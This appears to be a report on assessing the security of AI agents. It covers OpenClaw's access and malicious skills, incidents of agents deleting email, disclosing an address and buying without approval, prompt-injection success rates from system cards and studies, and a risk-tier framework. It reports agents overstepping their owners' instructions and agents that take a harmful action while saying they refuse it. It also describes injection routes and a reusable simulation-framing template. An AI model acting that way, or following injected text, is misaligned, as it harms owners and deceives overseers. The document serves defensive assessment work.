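### The access of a coding agent and the exposure of an inbox

OpenClaw can run any command on its host computer, read and write files, use the network and send messages. By default it runs commands without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as an intentional choice for a single trusted owner. This gives it similar access to a coding agent with approvals switched off. But OpenClaw may read whatever strangers send its owner, while a coding agent mostly reads code and documentation, often with a programmer nearby.

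The default settings limit who can give the agent orders. On most chat apps, an unknown sender gets a pairing code and the agent doesn't process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. But a stranger can still email the owner, and the agent will read that email when it next sorts the inbox.

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends using a separate agent with few or no tools to read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. This gives an attacker less control over what the main agent reads, though an instruction can still get through. The owner also has to restrict contact between the two agents, because agents on the same gateway can message each other by default. Otherwise, a hijacked reading agent could try asking the main agent to do things the reading agent can't, much as in the ServiceNow demonstration.

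Everyone who can message a shared agent can use all its tools, so a flatmate who is allowed to ask about the shopping list might also ask for the owner's tax return. OpenClaw supports one owner or one team of people who trust each other on each gateway, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways.

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, mapped ways to attack OpenClaw. The techniques it saw most often included prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. Configuration changes are especially serious for an agent that can edit its own files.

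### Malicious skills

The best evidence of actual criminal activity concerns skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Koi linked 335 of them to a single campaign. These skills had names that suggested ordinary uses, such as summarising YouTube videos, and their instructions told users to install extra software first. On a Mac, that software stole data. The Windows version, according to SC Media, was a password-protected file containing a keylogger, which records what a person types.

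The attackers didn't have to fool a model, since a person who followed the setup instructions would infect their own computer.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw* reports almost 400 fake skills for trading cryptocurrency, which may overlap with Koi's total. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed passwords or keys, according to TechInformed. Such flaws could be accidental.

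None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly, who later became OpenClaw's lead security advisor, provided a little evidence by publishing one himself as a demonstration. Paubox reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded it within eight hours.

In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending every skill published on ClawHub to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. VirusTotal compares the skill with known files and uses a language model to examine what its code does. ClawHub approves skills rated benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. The maintainers admit this is "not a silver bullet". The scan can miss a skill that contains no harmful code but tells the agent, in plain English, to send its owner's files to someone else.

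An organisation that allows OpenClaw should keep its own short list of reviewed skills and prevent the agent from installing others. Reviewers need to read each skill's instructions as carefully as its code.

### Exposed installations

Early in 2026 O'Reilly also found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Paubox explains that some owners had put the gateway behind a misconfigured reverse proxy, a server that passes outside requests on to another program. The gateway then treated all internet traffic as trusted, so a visitor could reach sensitive data without a password.

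A normal installation now accepts connections only from its own machine. The versions packaged as containers accept outside connections by default, so their owners must set up authentication. An assessor can test for outside access in a few minutes by trying to open the control page from a phone that isn't on the owner's network.

### The inbox deletion

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment and safety research at Meta. She had told it to "confirm before acting", Fortune (2026) reported. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

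Reports differ on how much email she lost. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that a large part of her inbox was deleted, while the headline in AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent tried to delete her emails.

Yue suspected that the size of her inbox was the cause. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. This is called context compaction, and it can drop an instruction given at the start of the session. Yue had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wasn't sure whether she had missed one.

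Her request for confirmation was only an instruction. A permission setting that blocked deletions until she approved them would have worked regardless of how the software summarised the session. Even a limit of ten deletions an hour would have given her time to reach the computer.

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, so she had not been reckless. But if the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and the test inbox was not, she could have learned little about this failure from the test. A test should use a copy of the real inbox, or one just as large. It should also include stopping the agent halfway through a task, from the device the owner will have with them.

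### What the maintainers changed

OpenClaw's largest update came out in August 2026. TechSpot reports that it contained roughly half of all the changes the project had ever accepted, so an assessment from the spring describes very different software.

According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, an approval now applies only to the exact command, session and person it was given for. If the command runs a script, the software checks that nobody has altered the script since the review. Each session can have one of four permission levels, from read-only to full access. Owners can see and withdraw the standing approvals that let scheduled tasks run. The agent can also use some passwords and keys without exposing them to the model, so a hijacked model can't include them in a message. Help Net Security adds that setup will no longer put an installation on a network without authentication.

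These are improvements, but several depend on the owner. Sessions that existed before the update keep their old permissions unless someone changes them. Commands still run directly on the computer by default, outside a sandbox. The protection for passwords covers only certain encrypted web requests, and the password store is not encrypted on disk. An assessor can tell little from the version number alone, so they should record the settings of the actual installation.

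### Meta's and OpenAI's versions

In September 2026 Meta launched an always-on agent called Muse, and OpenAI followed within days with agents called dots. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* advertises them as "built to handle everything".

Each dot gets its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). An owner therefore has no gateway to expose by accident, and a mistaken command can't delete files on their laptop unless they have connected it. A dot can still reach the data in connected apps, and it can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

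OpenAI also limits what a dot can do on its own initiative. When it researches something its owner didn't ask about, its tools are read-only, so it can't send messages, change anything in a connected app or operate a browser. Under the Rule of Two, this removes property C from the work that the owner is least likely to be watching. Later actions go through separate checks. An assessor should find out whether text from the research is still in the model's context during those later actions, because the dot could then follow an instruction hidden in a web page when it has more tools.

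Muse soon had a widely reported failure. A user named Matt Robb let it handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace, and it negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realise that anyone was coming, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) treats the case as a question of how much access such agents should have.

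Sood wrote in September that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given it. The second possibility is in some ways more worrying, because it would mean the permission screen had worked as designed. Someone who agrees to let an agent "handle the sale" may not think of that as permission to share their address. Requiring approval for purchases, as OpenAI does for dots, would not have helped, because Robb was the seller. An assessor should check for approval steps on disclosures and real-world meetings as well as on payments.

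The vendor's staff may also see private information. TechSpot reports that Meta used human contractors to handle some of Muse's calls in an internal experiment, but stopped after employees raised privacy concerns.

### How an agent gets permission to buy

An agent can buy things without any special payment technology. If it can operate a browser that is logged in to a shop with a saved card, it can place an order the same way its owner would. Newer methods put limits on the payment itself.

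| How the agent pays | What limits the loss | What the record can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved in the owner's shop account | The card's own limit | The order came from the owner's account |
| Separate card with a cap | The cap | Which card paid |
| Payment token | The shop, sum and expiry date set in the token | The payment provider allowed this shop to charge up to this sum |
| Signed mandate | The conditions in the mandate | Someone with the owner's key approved these conditions |

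OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Under the protocol, the shop receives a token instead of the card number. The token works only at that shop, for a limited time and up to an agreed amount.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same month, adds signed records called mandates. In the original version, an owner who is present sees the final basket and signs a mandate for those items at that price. An owner who will be absent signs one in advance that lets the agent complete a purchase if certain conditions are met, for example to buy two concert tickets for up to £200 when they go on sale. A shop or bank can check the signature and confirm that nobody has changed the conditions since the owner approved them.

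The difference between the two kinds of mandate matters more to an assessor than the cryptography. The first records consent to a particular purchase, while the second records consent to a range of purchases from which the model chooses. The assessor also needs to read the second mandate's limits carefully, since a cap of £50 per purchase allows a loss of £1,000 if the agent can buy 20 times.

### What a signature leaves open

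A valid mandate doesn't show that the agent made a sensible choice. If the owner authorises "good running shoes under £100", a dishonest seller can write a product page that makes poor shoes look ideal to a model. The agent could then buy them even though the signature, price and payment were all in order.

Disputes may become harder to resolve for the same reason. A customer whose card number was stolen can say they never approved the payment, but one whose agent booked a non-refundable hotel in the wrong city did approve a hotel within certain limits, and the hotel did nothing wrong. The mandate can help establish what the customer agreed to, but somebody still has to decide whether the customer, the seller or the agent's developer pays. The period for returning goods can also run out before the customer notices that the agent bought them.

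Shops may also refuse to deal with the agent. TechSpot reports that Amazon blocked Muse's attempts to shop there, arguing that the agent had not identified itself properly.

### Experiments with agents as buyers

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop and had agents based on several models choose products from it. They randomly varied each product's position on the page, price, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. Position strongly affected what the agents bought, although it has nothing to do with quality. The agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to prefer those the shop endorsed. When another AI made small changes to a seller's product description, that seller's share of sales sometimes rose substantially.

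*Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 study from Microsoft Research, simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid them. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some of the simulated businesses used fake credentials or prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but under the strongest injections GPT-4o sent all its payments to the dishonest businesses.

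These models are old, and newer ones may well resist manipulation better. The preference for the first offer is a separate weakness that costs the buyer money even if every seller is honest. A company can test its agent by giving it the same shopping task 20 times, with the products in a different order each time. If the agent's choice keeps changing, a person should probably choose the product and leave only the checkout to the agent.

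An approval step can fail too. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, to find cheap eggs. It was supposed to ask before any purchase, but it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking. A spending limit enforced by the card would have been more reliable than relying on the agent to decide when to ask.

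### Profiles and first questions

| Entry | Always-on personal agent | Agent that makes payments |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Messages, files and many accounts; sometimes every command on a computer | Money up to a limit, delivery addresses, past orders |
| Autonomy | L4–L5 | L4 if the owner approves each basket; close to L5 if it buys later within set conditions |
| Exposure | Anyone who can contact the owner, plus the authors of web pages and skills | Sellers, reviewers and advertisers |
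| Hardest to undo | Private information sent to someone else | Non-refundable purchases and cryptocurrency transfers |
| First question | Whose computer and accounts does it use? | What is the most it can spend, and what enforces that limit? |

Always-on agents nearly always have high autonomy and exposure, so access, which varies much more, is more useful for distinguishing one installation from another. An agent on a spare computer, with its own email address and a calendar its owner has shared, can embarrass its owner. An agent that runs on a work laptop with the owner's logins can also reach the employer's systems, possibly without the employer knowing the agent exists.

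For a payment agent, the answer to the first question should be a total daily or monthly spending limit, which the assessor should test by attempting a purchase that would take spending just above it. If the shop, bank or card provider rejects the payment, the limit works even when the model is wrong. If only the agent declines, the limit may exist only as an instruction to the model.

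## Testing how easily each kind of agent is hijacked

Testing for hijacking takes many attempts, while a single attempted purchase can show whether a spending limit works. A model doesn't respond the same way every time, so an attack that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Testers therefore report an attack success rate, which can vary widely within one test depending on whether they count attempts or scenarios. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 on coding in May 2026, 7% of the attempts worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 57.5% of the scenarios, and a vendor could accurately advertise either figure.

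### Choices that change the number

An assessor needs to know five things before using an attack success rate.

- Attempts or scenarios: a scenario is one task with one harmful goal, such as summarising an inbox while an email tries to get a file deleted. The per-attempt rate counts every try. The per-scenario rate counts the scenarios in which at least one try worked.
- Number of tries: extra tries can only raise the per-scenario rate, so "half of scenarios" means little without the number of tries in each.
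- Fixed or adaptive attacks: a fixed test replays a stored set of attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees how the agent responds and rewrites the attack.
- Safeguards on or off: many products add software that looks for injected instructions or blocks dangerous actions. Some tests switch it off to measure the model alone.
- What counts as success: some tests require only the harmful action, and others also require the agent to hide it from the user.

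Whether success is measured by attempt or by scenario can change which model looks safer. In the same coding test, 2.34% of attempts worked against Opus 4.7, a third of the rate for Opus 4.8. But the attacker broke 60% of the scenarios with Opus 4.7, slightly more than with Opus 4.8.

The per-scenario rate is more useful when an attacker can easily retry, for example through a contact form that starts a business-process agent. The per-attempt rate is more useful when the attacker probably gets one chance, as with a web page that an agent visits once.

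### Claude Opus 4.6 in three settings

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic gave separate results for coding, computer use and browsing. It tested coding and computer use with Shade, an adaptive attack tool made by the security company Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test had 389 scenarios with 10 attempts each.

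| Setting | Attempts that worked, safeguards off | Scenarios broken, safeguards off | Attempts that worked, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 0.49% | 2.83% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

The coding and computer-use figures are for extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The browser figures are for standard thinking, the only mode for which the card includes browser results with safeguards.

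The attacks in the coding and computer-use tests were not equally strong, which makes the two sets of results hard to compare. VentureBeat covered them under the heading "Why surface-level differences determine enterprise risk", which suggests that a company could worry much less about a coding agent than about one that operates a screen. But Anthropic had worked with Gray Swan to produce a stronger attacker for computer use, because the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 had already reached 0% on an earlier test. The old attacker also scored 0% against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, while the stronger one succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios.

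Gray Swan later trained a new version of the coding attacker against Opus 4.6 and older models, and by May it was succeeding in more than half of the scenarios against both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The 0% result for coding in February probably reflected a weak attacker as well as a strong model.

Anthropic expects lower hijacking rates in real deployments than in its computer-use test, because the test used simplified scenarios in which the model could always find the injection.

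### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each try has the same chance p of working and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, p is 0.178, so an attacker's chance of at least one success in ten tries would be 1 − 0.822^10, or about 86%. After 200 tries, success would be practically certain.

But the attacker failed in 21.4% of the scenarios even after 200 tries, so some scenarios must break easily and others hardly ever. The attacker's 78.6% success rate matches 11 of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic later gave 14 as the size of this test. If three scenarios never broke, attempts in the other 11 worked about 23% of the time on average.

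An assessor therefore can't use the single-attempt rate alone to work out the risk from repeated attacks. The vendor should supply a rate for each scenario, since an average of 18% could include one in which attacks succeed almost every time. If the company's own use resembles that scenario, the average would greatly understate its risk.

Small tests also produce noisy results. With 14 scenarios, one success in a previously unbroken scenario raises the per-scenario rate by 7.1 points. When Anthropic switched on safeguards for Opus 4.8 in computer use, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight because of a single success in 200 attempts.

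Even if none of n independent tries works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Two hundred failures are therefore compatible with a true rate of 1.5%, and it takes about 300 to support a claim of "below 1%". Tries within one scenario are not fully independent, so adding scenarios usually gives better evidence than adding tries.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

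Anthropic's cards show large improvements over about eight months, but the tests also changed. On the February browser test, with safeguards off and extended thinking on, the attacker succeeded in 18.77% of scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 2.06% against Opus 4.6. The attacker's success rate against later models was close to zero, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) to find stronger attacks in more complex web pages. In the new test, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 62.8% of the 129 scenarios. Because this test is harder, the higher figure doesn't show that the models got worse.

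Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, repeats the May results for Opus 4.8, so the next table compares three models on what appear to be the same tests. Each cell gives the share of attempts that worked, then the number of scenarios broken. Thinking was on and safeguards were off.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browser (129 scenarios) |
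|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 2.34%; 24 | 0.46%; 1 | 40.0%; 101 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 | 7.14%; 7 | 31.5%; 81 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 | 0.54%; 1 | 3.70%; 11 |

Opus 5 is clearly harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. But in computer use, Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack than Opus 4.7, so a company whose software switched automatically to Opus 4.8 in May would have become easier to attack.

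Anthropic defended Opus 4.8 as a better balance between resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms, in which the agent or its safeguards treat harmless text as an attack. Anthropic's browser safeguards showed this trade-off in February. With Opus 4.6, the updated safeguards let attacks through in three of 389 scenarios, up from one with the old safeguards, but they raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. Users may switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting them, so a vendor should report both rates.

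The effect of extended thinking is hard to predict. With it on, the share of hijacking attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. The test should use whichever mode the company will use.

Anthropic compares its models with other developers' using Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. Within 15 tries, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the direct comparison because the attacks came from a competition that had included it. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards while the others may have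 had some, so the test conditions did not obviously favour Claude.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a new best result on the same benchmark. The tested system included a classifier that can pass a request to Opus 4.8 to answer instead. An assessor should check whether the company's own product has this fallback, since without it the product differs from the system Anthropic tested. None of these figures carries over to later models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which each need their own results.

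### Is injection solved for browser agents?

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack worked against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder reported the result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but noted that OpenAI had said in December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem.

There is good reason for optimism. The attacks succeeded in 71 of the scenarios when Mythos 5's safeguards were off and in none when they were on. An attack also has to get past both the part of the safeguards that inspects what the agent reads, which Anthropic calls probes, and the part that blocks dangerous actions.

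However, the red-teamers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic warned in May that the attacks might miss weaknesses specific to other models, and the identical figures for Opus 4.8 suggest that the July test reused them. The result therefore shows that Opus 5 resists strong attacks designed for an older model. A determined attacker would design new attacks for Opus 5 and its safeguards. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

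Anthropic also had no results from people attacking Opus 5 live when the card came out, and a contest to collect them was still in preparation. For Opus 4.8, it had run an equivalent one-week contest with Gray Swan, in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes across 12 scenarios without knowing which model they were attacking.

The zero also applies only to auto mode, which combines the probes with the action blocker. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but users can work without auto mode, and the card gives no browser result for the probes alone. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 5 may have neither safeguard. The closest result to that company's situation is the one with safeguards off, where attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with thinking and 15 without.

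An attack success rate of zero does not always hold in later tests. In May, Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking off and safeguards on. In July, under auto mode, an attack succeeded in one of the 129 scenarios.

Anthropic argues that its tests give attackers unrealistic advantages, because real attackers don't know the deployment they are targeting and risk detection with every attempt. This argument is persuasive for a company's private agent but weaker for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy and send only the attack that works.

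Browser injection has probably become much harder against this product with these settings, but it is not solved. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* called the problem "far from" solved. An assessor still has reason to limit what a hijacked browser agent could do.

### A public competition

Vendors' own tests are easier to judge when compared with one that many outsiders took part in. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with a $40,000 prize pool in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

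Each participant wrote text for one place that an attacker could plausibly control, such as an email body or a code comment. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios the agent also had to hide the action from its user. In one, an email assistant had to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

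Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded. Reporting the success rate per submission instead of per attempt would have made the same agents look four times as vulnerable.

| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use, such as email, shopping and health records | 18 | 4.82% |
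| Computer use | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding | 15 | 2.51% |

Hijacking rates varied much more between models than between settings. The highest rate for a setting was less than twice the lowest, while the models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contrary to the general pattern, Opus 4.5 had a higher rate in computer use than in tool use. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding may have had the lowest rate because its scenarios looked more like the material developers use in safety training.

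Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. General ability was also a poor guide to resistance. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant, so a high benchmark score can't replace an attack test.

The researchers then replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A test built from attacks on weak models will therefore make a strong model look safer than it is, so it helps to ask a vendor which models its testers practised on. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios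 and on nine models, so nearly the same text could hijack more than one of a company's agents.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because real attackers usually know less about their target. But participants couldn't follow up over several turns, as a patient attacker might. The models are also old now, and most ran without a thinking mode enabled.

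### The same model in different software

A model's test results don't necessarily apply to every product that uses it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* by building simulated versions of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Salesforce. They gave an automated attacker up to ten rounds to hijack an agent that used GPT-5.1, kept the attacks that worked, and replayed them on eight other combinations of model and harness.

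In the 1,998 tasks where an outsider attacked an innocent user's agent, success rates ranged from 17.7% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% for Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues call Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 the most robust, but its rate was 25.2%. These rates are much higher than the competition's because the test contains only attacks that had already worked on one agent. When the researchers directly asked the agents to carry out the same harmful goals, almost all refused. A vendor who tested only with direct requests could therefore have reported a rate near zero.

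Changing the harness made a large difference to how often attacks worked. With GPT-5.2, they succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw, while success on ordinary tasks fell only from 80.5% to 78.5%. The gap in attack success may be partly because the researchers had developed the attacks on the Agents SDK. The lower hijacking rate also doesn't make OpenClaw the safer product, given how much it can access.

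The platform's results show three ways in which a test can mislead an assessor.

An agent can look secure because it is bad at completing tasks. GPT-OSS-120B had a fairly low attack success rate of 28.5%, but it completed only 36.2% of ordinary tasks and often failed at the attacker's task too. An attack success rate should always be reported with the success rate on ordinary tasks.

An agent can also take a harmful action and then say that it refuses to take it. Chen and colleagues often saw this in OpenAI's and Google's software, probably because that software runs several tool calls in one batch. A tester who read only the agent's final message would record a safe refusal. The researchers avoided this mistake by checking whether the simulated accounts had changed.

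Finally, a test can leave out the easiest route of attack. With Google's software, attacks worked 83.3% of the time through skills and 63.4% through tool descriptions, but 26.7% through content such as emails and web pages. Anthropic's system cards define prompt injection as an instruction hidden in tool results, which seems to leave out skills and tool descriptions. An agent could therefore do very well on Anthropic's tests and still be vulnerable to a malicious skill.

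### Which category is easiest to hijack?

The evidence doesn't support a fixed order. The next table compares the share of attacks that worked in different settings. Rates within a row are comparable, except in the first row, where the browser test used different attacks. Different rows come from different tests.

| Test | Coding | Browser or computer use | Business systems or other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
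| Opus 4.6, safeguards off | 0% | 17.8% computer use; 0.49% browser | No comparable figure |
| Public competition, 13 models | 2.51% | 3.13% computer use | 4.82% tool use |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 56.0% | 4.5% browser | 40.6% customer records |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 | 7.9% | 17.5% browser | 32.4% customer records |

Coding looks safest in three rows and most dangerous in the fourth. With Claude Code, attacks worked 12 times as often in coding tasks as in browser tasks, while with OpenClaw they worked more often in browser tasks. An assessor who assumes that an agent resists injection because it is a coding agent could be badly wrong.

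An agent's vulnerability depends most clearly on the service it uses. Chen and colleagues found agents generally more vulnerable in email, messaging and calendars than in payment and shopping services, where they often did not follow even obvious injections. This is a concern for always-on personal agents, which spend most of their time in messages. Payment agents are still at risk, since attacks in finance tasks worked 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro.

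### What vendors leave out

For most products, an assessor will find no attack success rate. The AI Agent Index has eight entries on safety, evaluation and social impact for each of its 30 products. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries.

| Category in the Index | Entries with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
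| Browser-based agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat applications with agentic tools | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The missing results matter especially for enterprise agents, because attacks on customer-record tasks worked at least 32% of the time against every capable agent on Chen and colleagues' platform. The vendors may have run tests without publishing the results, so a customer should ask for them under a confidentiality agreement before assuming that none exist.

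Of the 30 products, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The other vendors published at most a card for the underlying model, which leaves out the harness, tools and memory. Nine products had published scores for how well they do their work, often without safety results.

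Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, were more common. Staufer and colleagues found that 18 products had a bounty or another way to report vulnerabilities. These programmes help vendors find and fix flaws, but they don't reveal how often attacks succeed unless somebody also counts the failed attempts.

### How to commission a test

If the vendor has no relevant results, the company can pay for its own test. The invoice agent profiled earlier can serve as an example.

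1. Choose the harmful outcomes from the agent's profile. For the invoice agent, these would be a change to a supplier's bank details and an email that sends mailbox contents to an outsider.
2. Test the finished agent with its real instructions, tools and safeguards, on a copy that contains invented data.
3. Attack through every channel in the profile, including attachments and text already stored in the supplier database.
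4. Use adaptive attackers, tell them how the agent works, and agree in advance how many tries they get. An outsider can email the invoice agent as often as they like, so 200 tries per scenario would not be excessive.
5. Judge each attempt by what changed in the database and the outbox, whatever the agent's final message contains.
6. Run ordinary invoices through the same system, and count how many it processes correctly and how many harmless ones the safeguards block.

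The testers should report the number of tries and successes for each scenario, so that the company can calculate either rate. They should also repeat attacks that fail, because one failure is weak evidence that an attack is harmless. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many did not work.

### Results to demand for each category

For every category, an assessor should ask for the test's date, model, harness and settings; the attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with safeguards on and off; and the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. The table lists what else to request.

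| Category | Attacks the test should include | Results to demand |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Emails, shared files and search results, with the usual connectors and memory on | How often private data left, including through images or links in an answer |
| Browser agent | Hidden page text, text in screenshots, and links that open the agent | Results from attackers who practised on the current model, with the exact safeguards the company will use |
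| Coding agent | Bug reports, packages, project settings and tool descriptions | Scenarios broken within 200 tries with approval prompts off, and the share of openly malicious requests it refuses |
| Business-process agent | Forms, tickets, stored records and messages from other agents | A test of the company's finished agent, with a count of wrongly changed records |
| Always-on personal agent | Messages, calendar invitations, skills and memory files | A separate rate for each route, and how often a planted instruction still worked in a later session |
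| Agent that makes payments | Product pages, reviews and messages from sellers | The largest unauthorised payment, and whether the card or payment provider stopped it |

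## Turning a profile into a risk tier

A profile and a set of test results give an assessor dozens of facts about an agent, but the company still has to decide how strictly to control the agent. A risk tier (low, medium or high) helps the company decide this consistently across many agents. The ARC framework, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, sets the tier with a few explicit rules, so anyone can check the result by hand.

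### How ARC sets the tier

The assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions.

| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts, and a person can step in | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Decision scope | One task | One business function | The whole organisation |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions | Chained steps, where errors can spread | Continuous loops without a person |
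| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Third-party or cross-domain systems |
| Blast radius | One user | A team or department | The whole organisation or the public |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
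| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public data | Internal or confidential data | Regulated or most valuable data |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or infers new facts |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

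The assessor also picks an autonomy level from L1 to L5. The scores and the level then determine the tier:

- Low: every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Medium: the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5. A level of L3 or L4 also raises a borderline agent from low to medium.
- High: any dimension scores 3, or the agent works at L5.

A separate checklist covers concerns such as personal data and lending decisions, but it affects only the recommended controls. A team of agents gets the highest tier assigned to any of its members.

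The rules mention the average twice, but it never changes the result. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, which is below 1.5. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score above 1, which already rules out the low tier. The highest score alone therefore separates medium from low, although Liu and colleagues write that averaging helps.

An assessor can therefore skip the arithmetic and look for the highest number on the form. The L5 rule rarely matters either, because anyone who picks L5 should already have given the agent a 3 for autonomy. It mainly catches forms with inconsistent answers.

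The low tier is almost empty under these rules. An agent that creates or changes anything scores at least 2 on action authority, so no product that can change its surroundings, as the AI Agent Index requires, could be in the low tier. Even a read-only assistant scores 2 on persistence if it remembers the previous message in a chat.

### The scores for seven types of agent

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method by scoring a typical example of each of their seven types. Possible totals range from 12 to 36.

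| Type | Autonomy level | Total | Dimensions that score 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | L5 | 28 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | L3 | 25 | System reach, data egress | High |
| Physical agent | L5 | 23 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | High |
| Decision support system | L1–L2 | 17 | Data sensitivity | High |
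| Transaction agent | L3 | 15 | None | Medium |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete only) | L1 | 14 | None | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | L1–L2 | 14 | None | Medium |

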